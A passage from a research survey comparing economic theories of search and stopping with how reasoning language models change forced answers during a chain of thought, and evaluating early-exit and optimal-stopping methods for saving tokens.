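| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens | −28.6 | +7.9 | −36.5 |

In every row, the traces that kept running improved on average, and any drop in the curve occurred because other traces had finished. The evidence is weakest for the longest budgets, where the 95% interval for the change within traces runs from −4.4 to +21.8. All the models have at most 8 billion parameters, and all the problems are mathematical.

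The change within traces counts answers that became correct and subtracts those that became wrong, so it can be positive even if some traces lost a correct answer. In 40 of the smaller Qwen model's 367 traces, the forced answer went from correct to wrong at some point, although in most of these it was correct again by the end.

The human experiment avoided a shrinking group because an option submitted early still counted at every later moment. Researchers can do the same for models by counting each finished trace's final answer at every later point. In the example with four traces, accuracy would then stay at 75%.

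### Averages and percentages

A fixed group of traces can still produce a misleading average. Suppose that four traces each switch once from a wrong answer to the correct one, at steps 2, 4, 6 and 8:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trace B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trace C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
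| Trace D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 50% | 75% | 75% | 100% |

The average rises gradually even though each trace changes in a single jump. Four traces in which the probability of a correct answer grows by 25 percentage points at every second step would give the same average. With many traces that jump at scattered points, the curve would look smooth.

To tell sudden changes from gradual ones, a researcher needs repeated answers at each cut of individual traces. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) resampled continuations from individual tokens and used a statistical model to test whether the distribution of final answers shifted abruptly at any of them.

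Another common choice is to plot answers against the percentage of the trace completed. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) does this for five models on five benchmarks, and counts a model as committed from the first forced answer that matches its final one. Between 41% and 52% of tokens came after that point. Most models had committed on half of the questions when the trace was 40–60% complete.

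Measuring position as a percentage of a trace's final length keeps every trace in the average from beginning to end, so the group doesn't shrink. But nobody can calculate that percentage until the trace is over. A model that has written 2,000 tokens is 80% of the way through if it will stop at 2,500, but only 20% if it will stop at 10,000. Since long traces tend to come from hard problems, the percentage also contains information about difficulty that is not yet available to the model or an observer.

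A curve that levels off at 50% gives no rule for recognizing the halfway point, so it may not show that the model could stop there.

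## Testing for search

To test whether a model searches option by option, a researcher needs the order of its answers within individual traces. Researchers who force an answer after every sentence already have this data, although they collected it for other purposes.

### What the comparison requires

Forced answers can stand in for a searcher's provisional choices only if the task has a menu of options, the experimenter knows the value of each one, and the model ranks them the same way throughout. If the ranking changes partway through, returning to an earlier answer may be sensible.

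Multiple-choice questions meet the first requirement, but they usually have one correct option and several equally worthless ones. Someone who could judge each option on sight would have no reason to switch away from the correct one. Models do switch away from correct options, because their estimate of which option is correct changes as they reason. Caplin and Dean's theory allows a searcher to discover new options, but not to change their mind about an option they have already examined.

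### Returns to a dropped answer

When a forced answer switches from one option to another and back within a few sentences, it follows the pattern *x*; *y*; *x*, which no sequential searcher can produce. Datta and colleagues counted such flips lasting up to three steps. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-4B averaged 2.02 per trace, and the averages for all the models they tested ranged from 0.97 to 2.29. On the harder questions of GPQA Diamond, the average was 6.6.

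These counts leave out slower returns, but the number of switches gives a minimum for all returns. With four options, at most three switches can lead to an option the model has not yet held, so any further switches must be returns. Qwen3-4B averaged 3.59 switches per trace, but only 41.4% of its traces contained any. Those traces therefore averaged about 8.7 switches, including at least 5.7 returns. Smoothing with the hold-for-*k* rule removes most of these returns as noise, so the test must use the raw trajectories.

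The other 58.6% of traces contain no switches, so they are consistent with sequential search, but they are not evidence for it. A model would also produce traces without switches if it guessed an answer at the start and its later reasoning had no effect on that answer.

### Why an answer might come back

Datta and colleagues recorded the most probable option at each step, so random sampling did not cause the multiple-choice flips. A flip means that a different option became the most probable, though perhaps only by a small margin. Treating near-ties as ties would not reconcile the flips with the theory, because someone who holds two options as equally good and later keeps only one also contradicts it.

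The cue may cause some of the flips in forced answers. A model forced to answer just after a sentence about option C may copy C because it is the latest option in the text. The wrong answers that Zhou and colleagues inserted had this effect. If copying explains most flips, they should follow sentences that name the new option and often disappear when the researcher rewords the cue.

The model may also have re-examined an option. For example, it might favour A, calculate that C is better, then find a mistake in the calculation and return to A. It is still searching through the options one by one, but it can misjudge them. The students in the human experiment probably did the same when the sums were long. If this explains a flip, the text should contain a correction, and the flip should still appear when the cue is changed.

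*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) describes reasoning that might produce many such returns. On questions about what characters in a story believe, reasoning models that could see the answer options often stopped deducing step by step and looked for ways to justify one option or another. Removing the options made these models considerably more accurate, while the accuracy of Qwen3-8B without reasoning fell from 0.557 to 0.510. Showing answer options can therefore change how a model reasons as well as limit what it can answer.

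A third possible explanation is that the model gathers evidence about all the options at once, rather than examining them one at a time, and the forced answer shows which is ahead. If two options start with equal evidence and each sentence adds one unit to either of them with equal probability, the lead changes about 3.5 times on average over 101 sentences. Every change after the first is a return to a dropped option, even though the model in this example never re-examines anything.

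Models can assess list items in parallel, at least on simple tasks. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025) studied requests such as finding the fruit in a list. Certain attention heads, the components that let a model draw on earlier parts of a text, picked out the matching items. The model could also mark each item as a match or not while reading the list, in which case it would have assessed the options before writing any reasoning. Finding a fruit is much easier than answering a science question, so this shows only that parallel assessment is possible.

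Datta and colleagues recorded scores for all the candidate letters at each step, so their data could help separate these explanations. If evidence accumulates on all options, flips should occur mainly when two options are nearly level, and scores should also move for options that the latest sentence doesn't mention. If the model has re-examined one option, that option's score should change a lot after the sentence that corrects the earlier judgement. The published averages include only the leading option, so they aren't enough for this comparison.

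### Intermediate guesses

Open-ended problems don't list possible answers, but a model may still consider several. Scalena and colleagues come closest to observing these candidates. They record an intermediate guess when the forced answer differs from the final one and the model's confidence is above the midpoint between its confidence without reasoning and its confidence after the full trace.

On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b's traces with at least one intermediate guess averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for those without. This comparison appears to count every wrong intermediate answer, however unsure the model was. When Scalena and colleagues counted only confident guesses, the difference was smaller:

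| Problems | Median tokens with no guess | With one guess | With two or more guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 428 | 609 | 904 |
| GPQA Diamond | 1,092 | 1,395 | 1,800 |

On the ZebraLogic puzzles, the median token count rose from 1,126 with one confident guess to 7,034 with four. On AIME 2025, there was no significant relationship between the number of confident guesses and the token count.

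We would expect longer traces if each candidate takes time to examine. But a longer trace also has more sentences, so the researchers force more answers from it and have more chances to record a guess. Hard problems may also lead to longer traces and more wrong answers. A fairer comparison would use traces of the same problem and force the same number of answers from each.

Separate traces of one problem tend to produce the same guesses. Scalena and colleagues measured the overlap between two traces by dividing the number of guesses they share by the number of distinct guesses across both. The median was 0.71, or about five shared guesses out of seven. The model therefore seems to return to a small set of candidates for each problem, and a researcher could pool the guesses from many traces to reconstruct something like a menu.

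Some of these candidates may be partial results that the cue turned into answers. Traces that solve a problem by the same method pass through the same partial results, so their candidates would overlap even if the model never considered those results as final answers.

The guesses also appeared at similar points in different traces of the same problem, with a median standard deviation of 0.5% of the trace's length. But the figure was still only 1.1% when the researchers shuffled the positions between problems, so guesses seem to come at much the same stage whatever the problem.

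The order of the guesses matters more for a test of sequential search. If a model with fixed preferences replaces 20 with 19 in one trace, it should never replace 19 with 20 in another. Scalena and colleagues do not report the order, but anyone with their trajectories could work it out after restoring the traces that the filters removed.

### Why a mathematics problem is not a menu

The options in a menu of sums exist before the search begins, and finding the value of one gives no information about the others. A model solving a mathematics problem has to produce the candidate answers itself, and one may be a step towards the next. For example, the model changed its answer to the ages problem from 99 to 109 by adding the ten years it had left out, not by comparing two ages and preferring the larger one.

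The test is also too easy to pass when the answer could be any number. In the ages problem, the model never returned to an answer it had dropped, so the record fits sequential search, even though the move from 112 to 119 took it further from the correct answer. A model that guessed at random at each cut would usually pass too, because it would rarely pick the same number twice.

Solvers build up solutions to puzzles with many conditions piece by piece. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (2025) examined traces from DeepSeek-R1 on problems that ask whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a formula. The model seemed to explore a tree of possible assignments, going back when a branch failed, although it often stopped before exploring the whole tree. GPT-4o made one choice after another without going back. A model forced to answer partway through such a search has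 to fill in values for variables it has not reached, so its answer may not correspond to anything it has considered.

### Evidence on search order

Several recent studies vary the order of the options and record the final choice. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) gave models menus of 5 to 160 options with one correct answer. Accuracy fell as the menus grew, and the models increasingly chose options near the top.

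One experiment tested Llama-3.1-8B on menus of 80 options. The wrong option that the model rated highest was identified first, and the correct answer was then inserted at different positions. The later the correct answer appeared, the more often the model stayed with that wrong option. Written reasoning improved accuracy but did little to reduce the preference for early options.

This resembles how the students who read from top to bottom missed good options at the end of the list. However, a preference for early options does not require a search. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) tested eight models that return a probability for each option without generating any text, and all of them changed some of their answers when the researchers shuffled the options.

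Shopping experiments make a simple top-to-bottom explanation harder to defend. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), the effect of an item's position differed in size and direction between models. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that position still mattered when prompts led the models to give more weight to price.

A marketplace gives more direct evidence of which options a model examines, because the model has to contact a business to learn what it offers. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses, however many were available. Only Gemini-2.5-Flash contacted more as the list grew. The experiment therefore shows incomplete search without relying on the final choice, although a model may have used the listings to rule out some businesses before contacting any.

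*Many Solutions, One Answer* (Hou and Tang, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that models follow a search order. Its puzzles assign five entities to five values and have two, four or six valid solutions, any of which the model may give. On puzzles with six, the solution each model gave most often made up 58–72% of its valid answers, compared with 26% if it had chosen evenly. The models could nearly always produce the other solutions when an extra clue pointed to them.

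Hou and Tang compared two search procedures. Both fill in one entity at a time, try its values in the order listed in the prompt, and report the first complete solution. One takes the entities in order of their names, while the other starts with those that have the fewest possible values. Hou and Tang fixed the procedures' predictions for new puzzles before generating any answers. Where the procedures predicted different solutions, 42–48% of the answers from the three main models matched the fewest-values procedure and 11–16% matched name order.

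The researchers then reversed the order in which the prompt listed the values. This shifted 38–42 percentage points of the answers towards the solution that the predicted search would now reach first. A model with a fixed preference among the solutions would have given the same answers in either order. Researchers usually can't use final choices to test for satisficing because they don't know the search order, but here they could change it and predict the result.

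Even so, the procedures account for only about half to three-quarters of the answers, and they describe what the models chose rather than how they computed it. Hou and Tang also searched 24 traces per model for the first assignment the model tried out, for example by writing "Suppose E4 = V2". It matched the assignment that the predicted procedure would try first in 18 of 23 usable traces from Olmo-3.1-32B, but in only 10 of 24 from gpt-oss-20b and 13 of 24 from Qwen3-1.7B.

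The researchers cut these traces at nine points and sampled continuations instead of forcing immediate answers. Immediate answers would have been hard to use here because the share of valid solutions fell by 57–86 percentage points when the models had to answer without any reasoning. After the first trial assignment, two of the models were 11 and 18 percentage points more likely to finish with the original solution, and Qwen3-1.7B was 44 points more likely.

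### A proposed experiment with menus of sums

A direct test would give a language model the menus from the human experiment, so that every forced answer has a known dollar value. This is a proposal, and the numbers in the examples below are invented. It would take these steps:

1. Write menus of 10, 20 or 40 sums in words, with a label for each option.
2. Ask the model for the most valuable option and let it write a full trace.
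3. Cut the trace after every sentence and make the model name one label.
4. Replace each label with the option's value and check whether the values ever fall.

The sums must be hard enough that the model can't work them all out without writing. A small model such as Olmo-3-7B-Instruct can reliably add two four-digit numbers with no written reasoning, so the students' sums may be too easy. If the model names the best option from an empty prefix and never changes its answer, it passes the test without giving any evidence about search. The researcher should lengthen the sums until answers from an empty prefix are little better than guesses.

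The researcher should also give the model some menus of plain numbers. If it almost always picks the largest, as the students did, it has understood the goal, and later mistakes are more likely to come from the arithmetic or the search.

Early guesses need separate treatment. The students began each round with a $0 option selected, but a model forced to answer before it has done any reasoning may guess an option worth $15. If it then examines a $6 option and names that one, the value of its answer falls, even though it had not worked out what the first option was worth. One solution is to exclude forced answers that name an option before the trace has mentioned it, and to report how many were excluded.

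### Scoring the answers

Suppose cutting a chain of thought at five successive points gives answers worth $4, $9, $6, $12 and $12, and the last two name the same option. The fall from $9 to $6 violates the improvement condition. It also lowers the index that Caplin and colleagues used, which is the largest share of observations that can be kept without a violation. The size of that drop depends on what counts as an observation.

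Their subjects' records contained one entry for each selection, however long it lasted. By that count, the model made four selections, worth $4, $9, $6 and $12. Removing either the $9 or the $6 leaves a rising sequence, so the index is 3/4. If the researcher counts cuts instead, four of the five remain and the index is 4/5.

Frequent cutting therefore inflates the index by cuts. If the model kept the $12 option for another 20 cuts, this index would rise to 24/25, although the model had made no further choice. Counting selections instead of cuts avoids this. Caplin and colleagues' other measure, the smallest total change in value that would remove the violations, is $3 here, because the researcher could raise the $6 to $9 or lower the $9 to $6.

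An index of 3/4 means little on its own. If four options with different values appear in random order, 10 of the 24 possible orders score at least 3/4. The researcher needs many menus and should compare the model's records with simulated ones that have the same number of selections in each menu, as Caplin and colleagues did for their subjects.

The simulations must count observations the same way the analysis of the real data does. Suppose a model picks four options at random from a menu of 40 and keeps each for ten cuts. Its index by cuts would average about 60%, whereas 40 independent random picks would average roughly 25%. The model would seem to search far better than chance only because it kept each answer for longer.

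### Shuffled menus and options named in the trace

Shuffling a menu changes the position of each option but not its value. If the model works through the options from top to bottom, their order in its trace should change with the menu. If it starts with the easiest sums, it should still reach the options with short sums first. The researcher should also assign new labels at random, in case the model favours particular letters or numbers.

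The order of the forced answers alone would show only part of the search. Caplin and colleagues could not see options that a subject examined but never selected, and suggested combining their method with eye tracking or a similar record. For a model, a written trace can provide such a record. It may include options that the model did not really evaluate and omit some that it evaluated without writing them down, but it can show when the model worked out a sum and what value it found.

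This makes a stricter test possible. At each cut, a sequential searcher should hold the best option evaluated so far. A model that only repeats the latest option in its text would give different answers, as the earlier example shows if the trace evaluates the options in this order:

| Cut | Option just evaluated | Best so far | Forced answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4 | $4 | $4 |
| 2 | $9 | $9 | $9 |
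| 3 | $6 | $9 | $6 |
| 4 | $12 | $12 | $12 |
| 5 | $12, checked again | $12 | $12 |

Only the third cut separates the two explanations, because it is the only one where the latest option is not also the best. At that cut, the model repeats the latest option. Researchers should therefore place many cuts just after the model has evaluated a poor option. If the model keeps naming the better option it found earlier, copying the latest one can't explain the answer.

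The values written in the trace can also help distinguish arithmetic errors from errors in choice. If the model had calculated that the $6 option was worth $10, switching to it from the $9 option would have been right by the model's own figures but would still violate the improvement condition under the true values. Scoring each trace with both sets of values would show how many violations come from miscalculation and how many remain.

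## Testing for stopping

With the menus of sums, a researcher could also see how much a model's selected option was worth when its reasoning ended. Researchers often confuse two questions about stopping. One is what makes a model end its own trace, the behavioural question that Caplin and colleagues asked about their students. The other is when an engineer should cut the trace off, which depends on how much a correct answer is worth compared with the computation. A model could follow its own consistent stopping rule and still write far more than the engineer would want to pay for.

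### Why the last switch is not the end of search

A searcher who keeps looking but finds nothing better holds the same option as one who has stopped, so Caplin and colleagues did not count every final selection as a stop. A model's closing marker shows exactly when the trace ended, but it doesn't show what the model did between its last change of answer and the end of the trace.

If a model satisfices in the simplest way, its trace should end as soon as it finds a good enough answer. The tail, the text after the last switch, should then be almost empty. A long tail should appear only when no answer was good enough, because the model would then go through all the remaining options. On mathematics problems, Datta and colleagues measured average tails of 25–51% of the reasoning.

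A search that never stops early would leave tails of about that length. Suppose that someone examines *n* options in random order and always holds the best so far. The last switch comes when they reach the best option of all, which is equally likely to be in any position. If they switch at least once, the best option was not the first, and the expected share of the search after the last switch is

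(*n* − 2) / (2*n*).

This is 40% for ten options and 47.5% for forty. Mathematics problems don't come with a fixed list of options, so the match is only suggestive, but the provisional answer can clearly stay the same through a long final stretch of the search without the searcher having settled on anything.

A satisficer who finds nothing good enough leaves the same kind of tail as an exhaustive searcher, so average tail length can't distinguish the two, but the quality of the final answer might. A satisficer's long tails should end in poor answers, because a good answer would have ended the search. For an exhaustive searcher, tail length and answer quality are unrelated.

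If confidence is used as a measure of an answer's quality, the evidence goes against simple satisficing. In many of DeepSeek-R1's recall traces, the probe that Boppana and colleagues trained gave the final answer at least 90% confidence throughout, yet the model still wrote out its reasoning. A rule of stopping at a reservation level could explain those traces only if the level were well above 90%.

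### What the tail may be for

The model may be using the tail to check its answer. If a check finds a mistake, the model changes its answer and the last switch moves later, so the tail can contain only checks that left the answer unchanged. Suppose a model checks every answer once and this corrects a wrong answer in 5% of cases. Checking then raises accuracy by five percentage points, even though it appears to have no effect in 95% of traces.

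When Zhou and colleagues inserted wrong answers, most forced answers changed, but most continuations still ended correctly, so later reasoning can apparently undo some errors. A direct test would be to alter an intermediate result just before the last switch in the forced answer. If the reasoning after that switch consists of checking, the model should often correct the error, and its trace should get longer when it does.

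A second possibility is that the model has learned to write at a certain length. Boppana and colleagues point out that rewards for correct answers don't discourage unnecessary text. Parekh and Goyal found signs of a fixed format in programming problems. Their probe scored 43 traces as highly redundant, and 31 of these restarted a finished derivation under a heading such as "Solution" or "Explanation". Of the 72 traces without redundant text, 2 did so. If the model has learned a typical length, the tail should depend more on the type of question than on how sure the model is.

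Parekh and Goyal also report that the most redundant third of traces were right about 33% of the time, and the least redundant third about 9%. They conclude that the model performs confidence once it knows the solution. Part of the difference in accuracy follows from their definition, because a trace that never reaches a correct answer counts as having no redundant text.

The model may instead have a high reservation level. Datta and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-20B at medium and high effort, which offers a partial test. High effort produced much longer tails on mathematics and lengthened them from 170 to 577 tokens in tool selection. If high effort raised the reservation level, the model should have tried more candidate answers, but the average number of switches on mathematics fell slightly. The extra text looks more like additional checking, or the result of requiring more confidence in the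 same answer. Researchers could test the second explanation by comparing the model's confidence at the end of the trace under the two settings.

Finally, the tail may have no effect on the answer, which is how Scalena and colleagues interpret their results. They caution that the text could still have another use, such as adjusting the model's confidence or helping it with a user's next question. A researcher could cut traces at the last switch, let the model write its full response, and then ask follow-up questions. If the explanations and later answers were as good as those produced with the whole trace, the case that the tail is useless would be much stronger.

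These explanations can also be true together. A model may check an answer once for good reason and then restate it from habit.

### Fitting a reservation level to a model

The probit from the human experiment could be adapted by replacing an option's dollar value with the model's confidence in its current answer. At each cut, the model either ends its trace or continues. If *p<sub>i</sub>* is its confidence at cut *i*, *ρ* the reservation level and *σ* the size of the random noise, the probability of ending there is

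Pr(stop at *i*) = Φ((*p<sub>i</sub>* − *ρ*) / *σ*).

A researcher would record confidence at every cut, leave out traces that hit the token limit, and find the *ρ* that best predicts where the remaining traces ended. No study appears to have done this.

Long tails would distort the estimated reservation level. Suppose a model reaches 99% confidence and writes 20 more sentences before it stops. It has stopped once in 20 decisions, so the fitted probability of stopping is 5% per sentence. With *σ* set at 0.05, the estimated reservation level is 107%, which no answer could reach. If the researcher measures confidence in log-odds and sets *σ* at 1, the same trace gives a level of 99.8%, which looks plausible. The choice of scale can therefore determine whether the model appears to satisfice.

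The share of correctly predicted decisions would also mislead. In this example, a rule that always predicts "continue" is right 95% of the time. A better test would add the number of tokens written so far, *n<sub>i</sub>*, as a second predictor:

Pr(stop at *i*) = Φ(*a* + *b p<sub>i</sub>* + *c n<sub>i</sub>*).

If the model satisfices, *b* should be large and *c* close to zero, and the reverse should hold if it stops out of habit at a certain length. Confidence usually grows with the length of the trace, so to separate their effects the researcher would need many questions on which the model became confident at different times.

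Confidence is a poor substitute for value. A $9 option is worth $9 however long the subject looks at it, but a model's confidence in a single answer can rise from 70% to 95% as it writes more in support of that answer. The theory describes a person who gains by finding a better option, and a model whose confidence rises this way has found no new option.

Confidence may also be wrong. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) asked models how sure they were of their answers to factual questions. Stated confidence differed from actual accuracy by about 62 percentage points on average, and rescaling reduced the gap to about 3. Other measures do better. Boppana and colleagues found that their probe's confidence closely matched the accuracy of forced answers. But a model that stops early because it overestimates its chances of being right may be following a strict rule with bad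 information, and the probit would give a low estimate of its reservation level.

With the menus of sums, a researcher could avoid most of these problems by fitting the original probit almost unchanged, which would give a reservation level in dollars.

A model that can follow a stopping rule doesn't necessarily use one. Ding and colleagues gave models a puzzle in which one of several boxes holds a prize and each check reduces the prize's value. When told how likely each box was to hold the prize, even the small reasoning model Qwen3-8B could follow the best policy. On more realistic tasks, where an agent had to decide whether to look up a fact or test a program, models did not stop optimally, even after reinforcement learning. They did better when given estimates of the relevant probabilities. This suggests that the models could weigh the benefits of checking against its drawbacks but lacked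 accurate probability estimates, though the experiments tested decisions about gathering outside information, not about how long to reason.

### Sampling whole answers

To get a good response from a model, an engineer can generate several and keep the best. The usual method, best-of-*N*, draws a fixed number of complete answers, scores each with a reward model (a model trained to rate responses) and returns the top one. Economists call this fixed-sample search. It draws as many answers for a prompt whose first answer is excellent as for one whose answers are all poor.

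*Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) replaces the fixed number of answers with the reservation rule from search theory, which the economist Martin Weitzman derived in the 1970s. An answer's score replaces an option's value, and the cost *c* of generating another answer replaces the inspection cost. The best policy is to generate answers until one's score reaches the reservation level *τ*.

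The distribution of scores for a new prompt is unknown, so Kalayci and colleagues estimate it from the answers drawn so far and deliberately set the level too high at first. If scores follow an exponential distribution with mean *μ*, then *τ* = *μ* ln(*μ*/*c*). With a mean of 4 and a cost of 0.4, the level is 9.2. Early on, their method raises the estimated mean by half, which gives a level of 16.2, and this increase shrinks as scores accumulate. The rule therefore tends to draw too many answers rather than too few. On two collections of user prompts, a practical version matched the rewards of best-of-*N* with 15–35% fewer answers.

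Wan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BEACON*, take a Bayesian approach. They assume that scores follow a normal distribution with unknown mean and spread, draw three answers, and update their estimates after each further one. Sampling ends when the expected gain from continuing no longer exceeds its cost. Widely scattered scores favour another draw because the next answer could be much better. On mathematics problems, with one of two reward models, they obtained these results:

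| Model | Accuracy, one answer | Accuracy, best of 32 | Accuracy, BEACON | Average answers drawn by BEACON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 20.0% | 33.4% | 32.8% | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.0% | 55.2% | 54.0% | 6.5 |
| Grok-3-Mini | 89.0% | 95.5% | 94.8% | 5.0 |

The savings look much larger than those of Kalayci and colleagues, but the baseline is easier to beat. Accuracy may level off long before 32 answers, in which case a fixed sample of seven would also save most of the computation. Comparing methods at equal quality, as Kalayci and colleagues do, isolates the benefit of deciding when to stop. Drawing answers one after another also takes longer than generating them all at once, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge.

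Separate answers fit search theory much better than steps within one trace. Each answer is an independent draw from the same distribution, so a poor answer doesn't make the next one worse, and a good one remains available after further draws. Each complete answer also has its own score. Steps in a trace depend on everything before them, and further reasoning can replace a correct answer with a wrong one. The score is only the reward model's estimate of quality, so a rule that finds the highest-scoring answer quickly may not find the best one.

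Independence also explains why a single reservation level is enough for searchers: those who draw from the same distribution and hold equally good options have the same prospects. This need not be true of traces with equally good current answers, since one may be a line away from the solution while another is following an approach that will fail.

### How badly a threshold can do

Many early-exit methods end the reasoning when the estimated probability that the current answer is correct passes a fixed threshold. Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Pruner*, prove that even the best threshold can do arbitrarily badly. They score a policy by its accuracy minus a price *λ* for each token. The optimal rule is to stop when

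*A* ≥ *C*,

where *A* is the accuracy of the current answer and *C* is the expected score from continuing and then stopping at the best time, less the cost of the extra tokens. A threshold rule compares *A* with a constant instead.

Their proof needs only two states, which are equally likely. In both, the current answer has a small probability *ε* of being right. From the good state, one more token leads to a certainly correct answer. From the bad state, the model writes *M* more tokens and ends up wrong. The best policy continues in the good state and stops in the bad one, which gives an expected score of

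(1 − *λ*)/2 + *ε*/2.

Accuracy is the same in both states, so a threshold rule must either stop in both or continue in both. Stopping in both states gives a score of *ε*, and continuing in both gives (1 − *λ* − *λM*)/2, which is below *ε* if *M* is large enough. The best policy's score is then (1 − *λ*)/(2*ε*) + 1/2 times the best threshold rule's score, and this ratio grows without limit as *ε* shrinks.

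With *ε* = 0.01, a penalty of 0.0001 per token and *M* = 10,000, the best policy scores about 0.505. Continuing in both states scores slightly less than zero, so the best threshold rule stops in both and scores 0.01, about one fiftieth of the best policy's score. The bad state is plausible, because one of the models Ehab and colleagues tested averaged 9,873 tokens on AIME problems. The good state, where a single token settles the answer, is much less realistic.

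Zhou and colleagues showed that two traces can have the same accuracy if allowed to finish, even though stopping helps one and harms the other. The theorem complements their argument with traces that have the same accuracy if stopped now but different accuracy if continued. A sound stopping rule therefore needs both accuracies and the price of tokens.

The theorem describes the worst case but not how often it arises. In practice the gap was modest. Ehab and colleagues trained a small addition to each model to decide after every paragraph whether to stop, and compared it with threshold methods. One of these, FlashThink, stops when another language model classifies the reasoning as sufficient. Averaged over three sets of mathematics problems, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B reached 71.1% accuracy with 3,671 tokens using the trained addition, and 69.8% with 3,719 using FlashThink. For GPT-OSS-20B, the results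 were practically equal, at 82.7% with 2,189 tokens for the trained addition and 82.9% with 2,181 for FlashThink.

### What early exit saves and costs

Several studies have used probes to decide when to stop. Datta and colleagues trained theirs to predict whether the current answer matches the final one. The probe used by Boppana and colleagues predicts the answer directly, so the model doesn't have to produce one. Scalena and colleagues stop when their probe has classified the answer as final for a chosen number of consecutive sentences. Their results appear below with those of the trained policy:

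| Study | Model and task | Reasoning tokens saved | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datta and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, multiple choice and mathematics | 500 per question | falls by less than 2% |
| Datta and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 1,000 per question | falls by about 4% |
| Boppana and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 68% | 97% of full accuracy kept |
| Boppana and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, GPQA Diamond | 50% | 97% of full accuracy kept |
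| Scalena and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b, MATH-500, one sentence | 39% | 89% of full accuracy kept |
| Scalena and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b, MATH-500, five sentences | 26% | 98% of full accuracy kept |
| Ehab and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GSM8K | 59% | 88.7% to 88.0% |
| Ehab and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 61% | 77.4% to 78.1% |
| Ehab and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME | 7% | 48.0% to 47.1% |

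In their abstract, Boppana and colleagues report token savings of up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA Diamond, at similar accuracy. Changing the threshold can easily produce such differences, because a stricter threshold saves fewer tokens but loses fewer correct answers. A single figure therefore describes only one setting of a method.

Keeping 89% of full accuracy can also be a larger loss than it sounds. If a model gets 80% of problems right with full traces, it gets about 71% right with early exit. The probe of Scalena and colleagues, trained on mathematics, did worse on logic puzzles, where accuracy fell from 97% to 86% and early exit saved only 6% of tokens.

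Stopping a chain of thought early may save no tokens once those in the answer are counted. When Ehab and colleagues cut traces very early and let the models respond freely, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B continued reasoning in its answer, while GPT-OSS-20B gave only the answer. For the main results, the researchers prevented the extra reasoning by writing the start of the answer themselves.

Zhou and colleagues asked how much any stopping rule could gain. They applied many rules to recorded traces, 110 from a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 80 from one with 7 billion. Each rule could use only the information available at the time, and every forced answer counted as 48 tokens. For comparison, they included perfect stopping, which uses the answer key to end each trace at its best point.

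| Rule | Accuracy, 1.5B | Tokens, 1.5B | Accuracy, 7B | Tokens, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | 77.3% | 2,808 | 77.5% | 3,015 |
| Perfect stopping | 79.1% | 1,713 | 80.0% | 1,836 |
| Alarm for expected losses | 74.5% | 2,624 | 73.8% | 2,767 |
| Vote among forced answers | 71.8% | 3,087 | 65.0% | 3,315 |
| Stop when answers agree | 65.5% | 1,625 | 61.3% | 1,535 |

Perfect stopping raised accuracy by 1.8 and 2.5 percentage points, or two traces in each sample, and saved 39% of tokens. None of the 44 practical configurations for the smaller model or the 21 for the larger one improved accuracy while using fewer tokens. Rules that saved tokens on the smaller model lowered its accuracy by 0.9 to 45.5 points. Zhou and colleagues' own alarm did no better than cutting every trace at a fixed length that used the same number of tokens on average.

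Stopping when answers agree lowered the smaller model's score by about 12 points and the larger model's by about 16. An answer that has stayed the same for a while may still change, and a rule applied during the trace can't use the later answers that would show this.

The replay doesn't cover every method. Zhou and colleagues had forced answers only every 512 tokens, roughly ten times the length of a reasoning step, and two published rules never stopped a trace at their original settings. The researchers also had no token probabilities, so they could not test rules based on the model's confidence in its answer. Better rules may exist, but none could gain more than perfect stopping does on these traces at these cuts.

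These results agree with the more favourable ones when accuracy and token use are considered separately. The probes mostly save tokens, with some loss of accuracy. Better answers are a minor benefit at most, because the models that Zhou and colleagues studied rarely lost a correct answer by continuing. The exception is the small accuracy gain on MATH-500 in the first table, which is well below the limit for perfect stopping in the second.

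An engineer may still be right to stop when more reasoning would help. Zhou and colleagues add a cost term to their comparison, so that continuing is worthwhile only if

finish accuracy − stop-now accuracy > *λ* × expected number of further tokens.

Suppose 3,000 more tokens would raise accuracy by two percentage points, or 0.02. With a penalty of 0.00001 per token, the total penalty is 0.03, which is more than the gain, so the engineer should stop the model. With a penalty of 0.000002 per token, the total is only 0.006, so the engineer should let the model continue.

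### Training against text after the answer

Parekh and Goyal train a model to write less after the correct answer becomes available, instead of stopping it from outside. They first force answers at every step of the original model's traces, label all steps after the first correct answer as redundant, and train a probe to recognize such steps. During reinforcement learning, the model writes eight solutions to each problem. A frozen copy of the original model processes them, and the probe estimates how redundant each one is. A correct solution that scores above a threshold gets no reward.

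The next table compares this training with and without the filter. Redundancy is the percentage of traces that the probe flagged, except in the ToolUse row.

| Task | Test cases | Redundancy | Length of reasoning | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 500 | 0.6% to 0% | 19% shorter | 77.8% to 83.0% |
| MMLU-Redux | 500 | 1.6% to 0.8% | 5% longer | 62.4%, unchanged |
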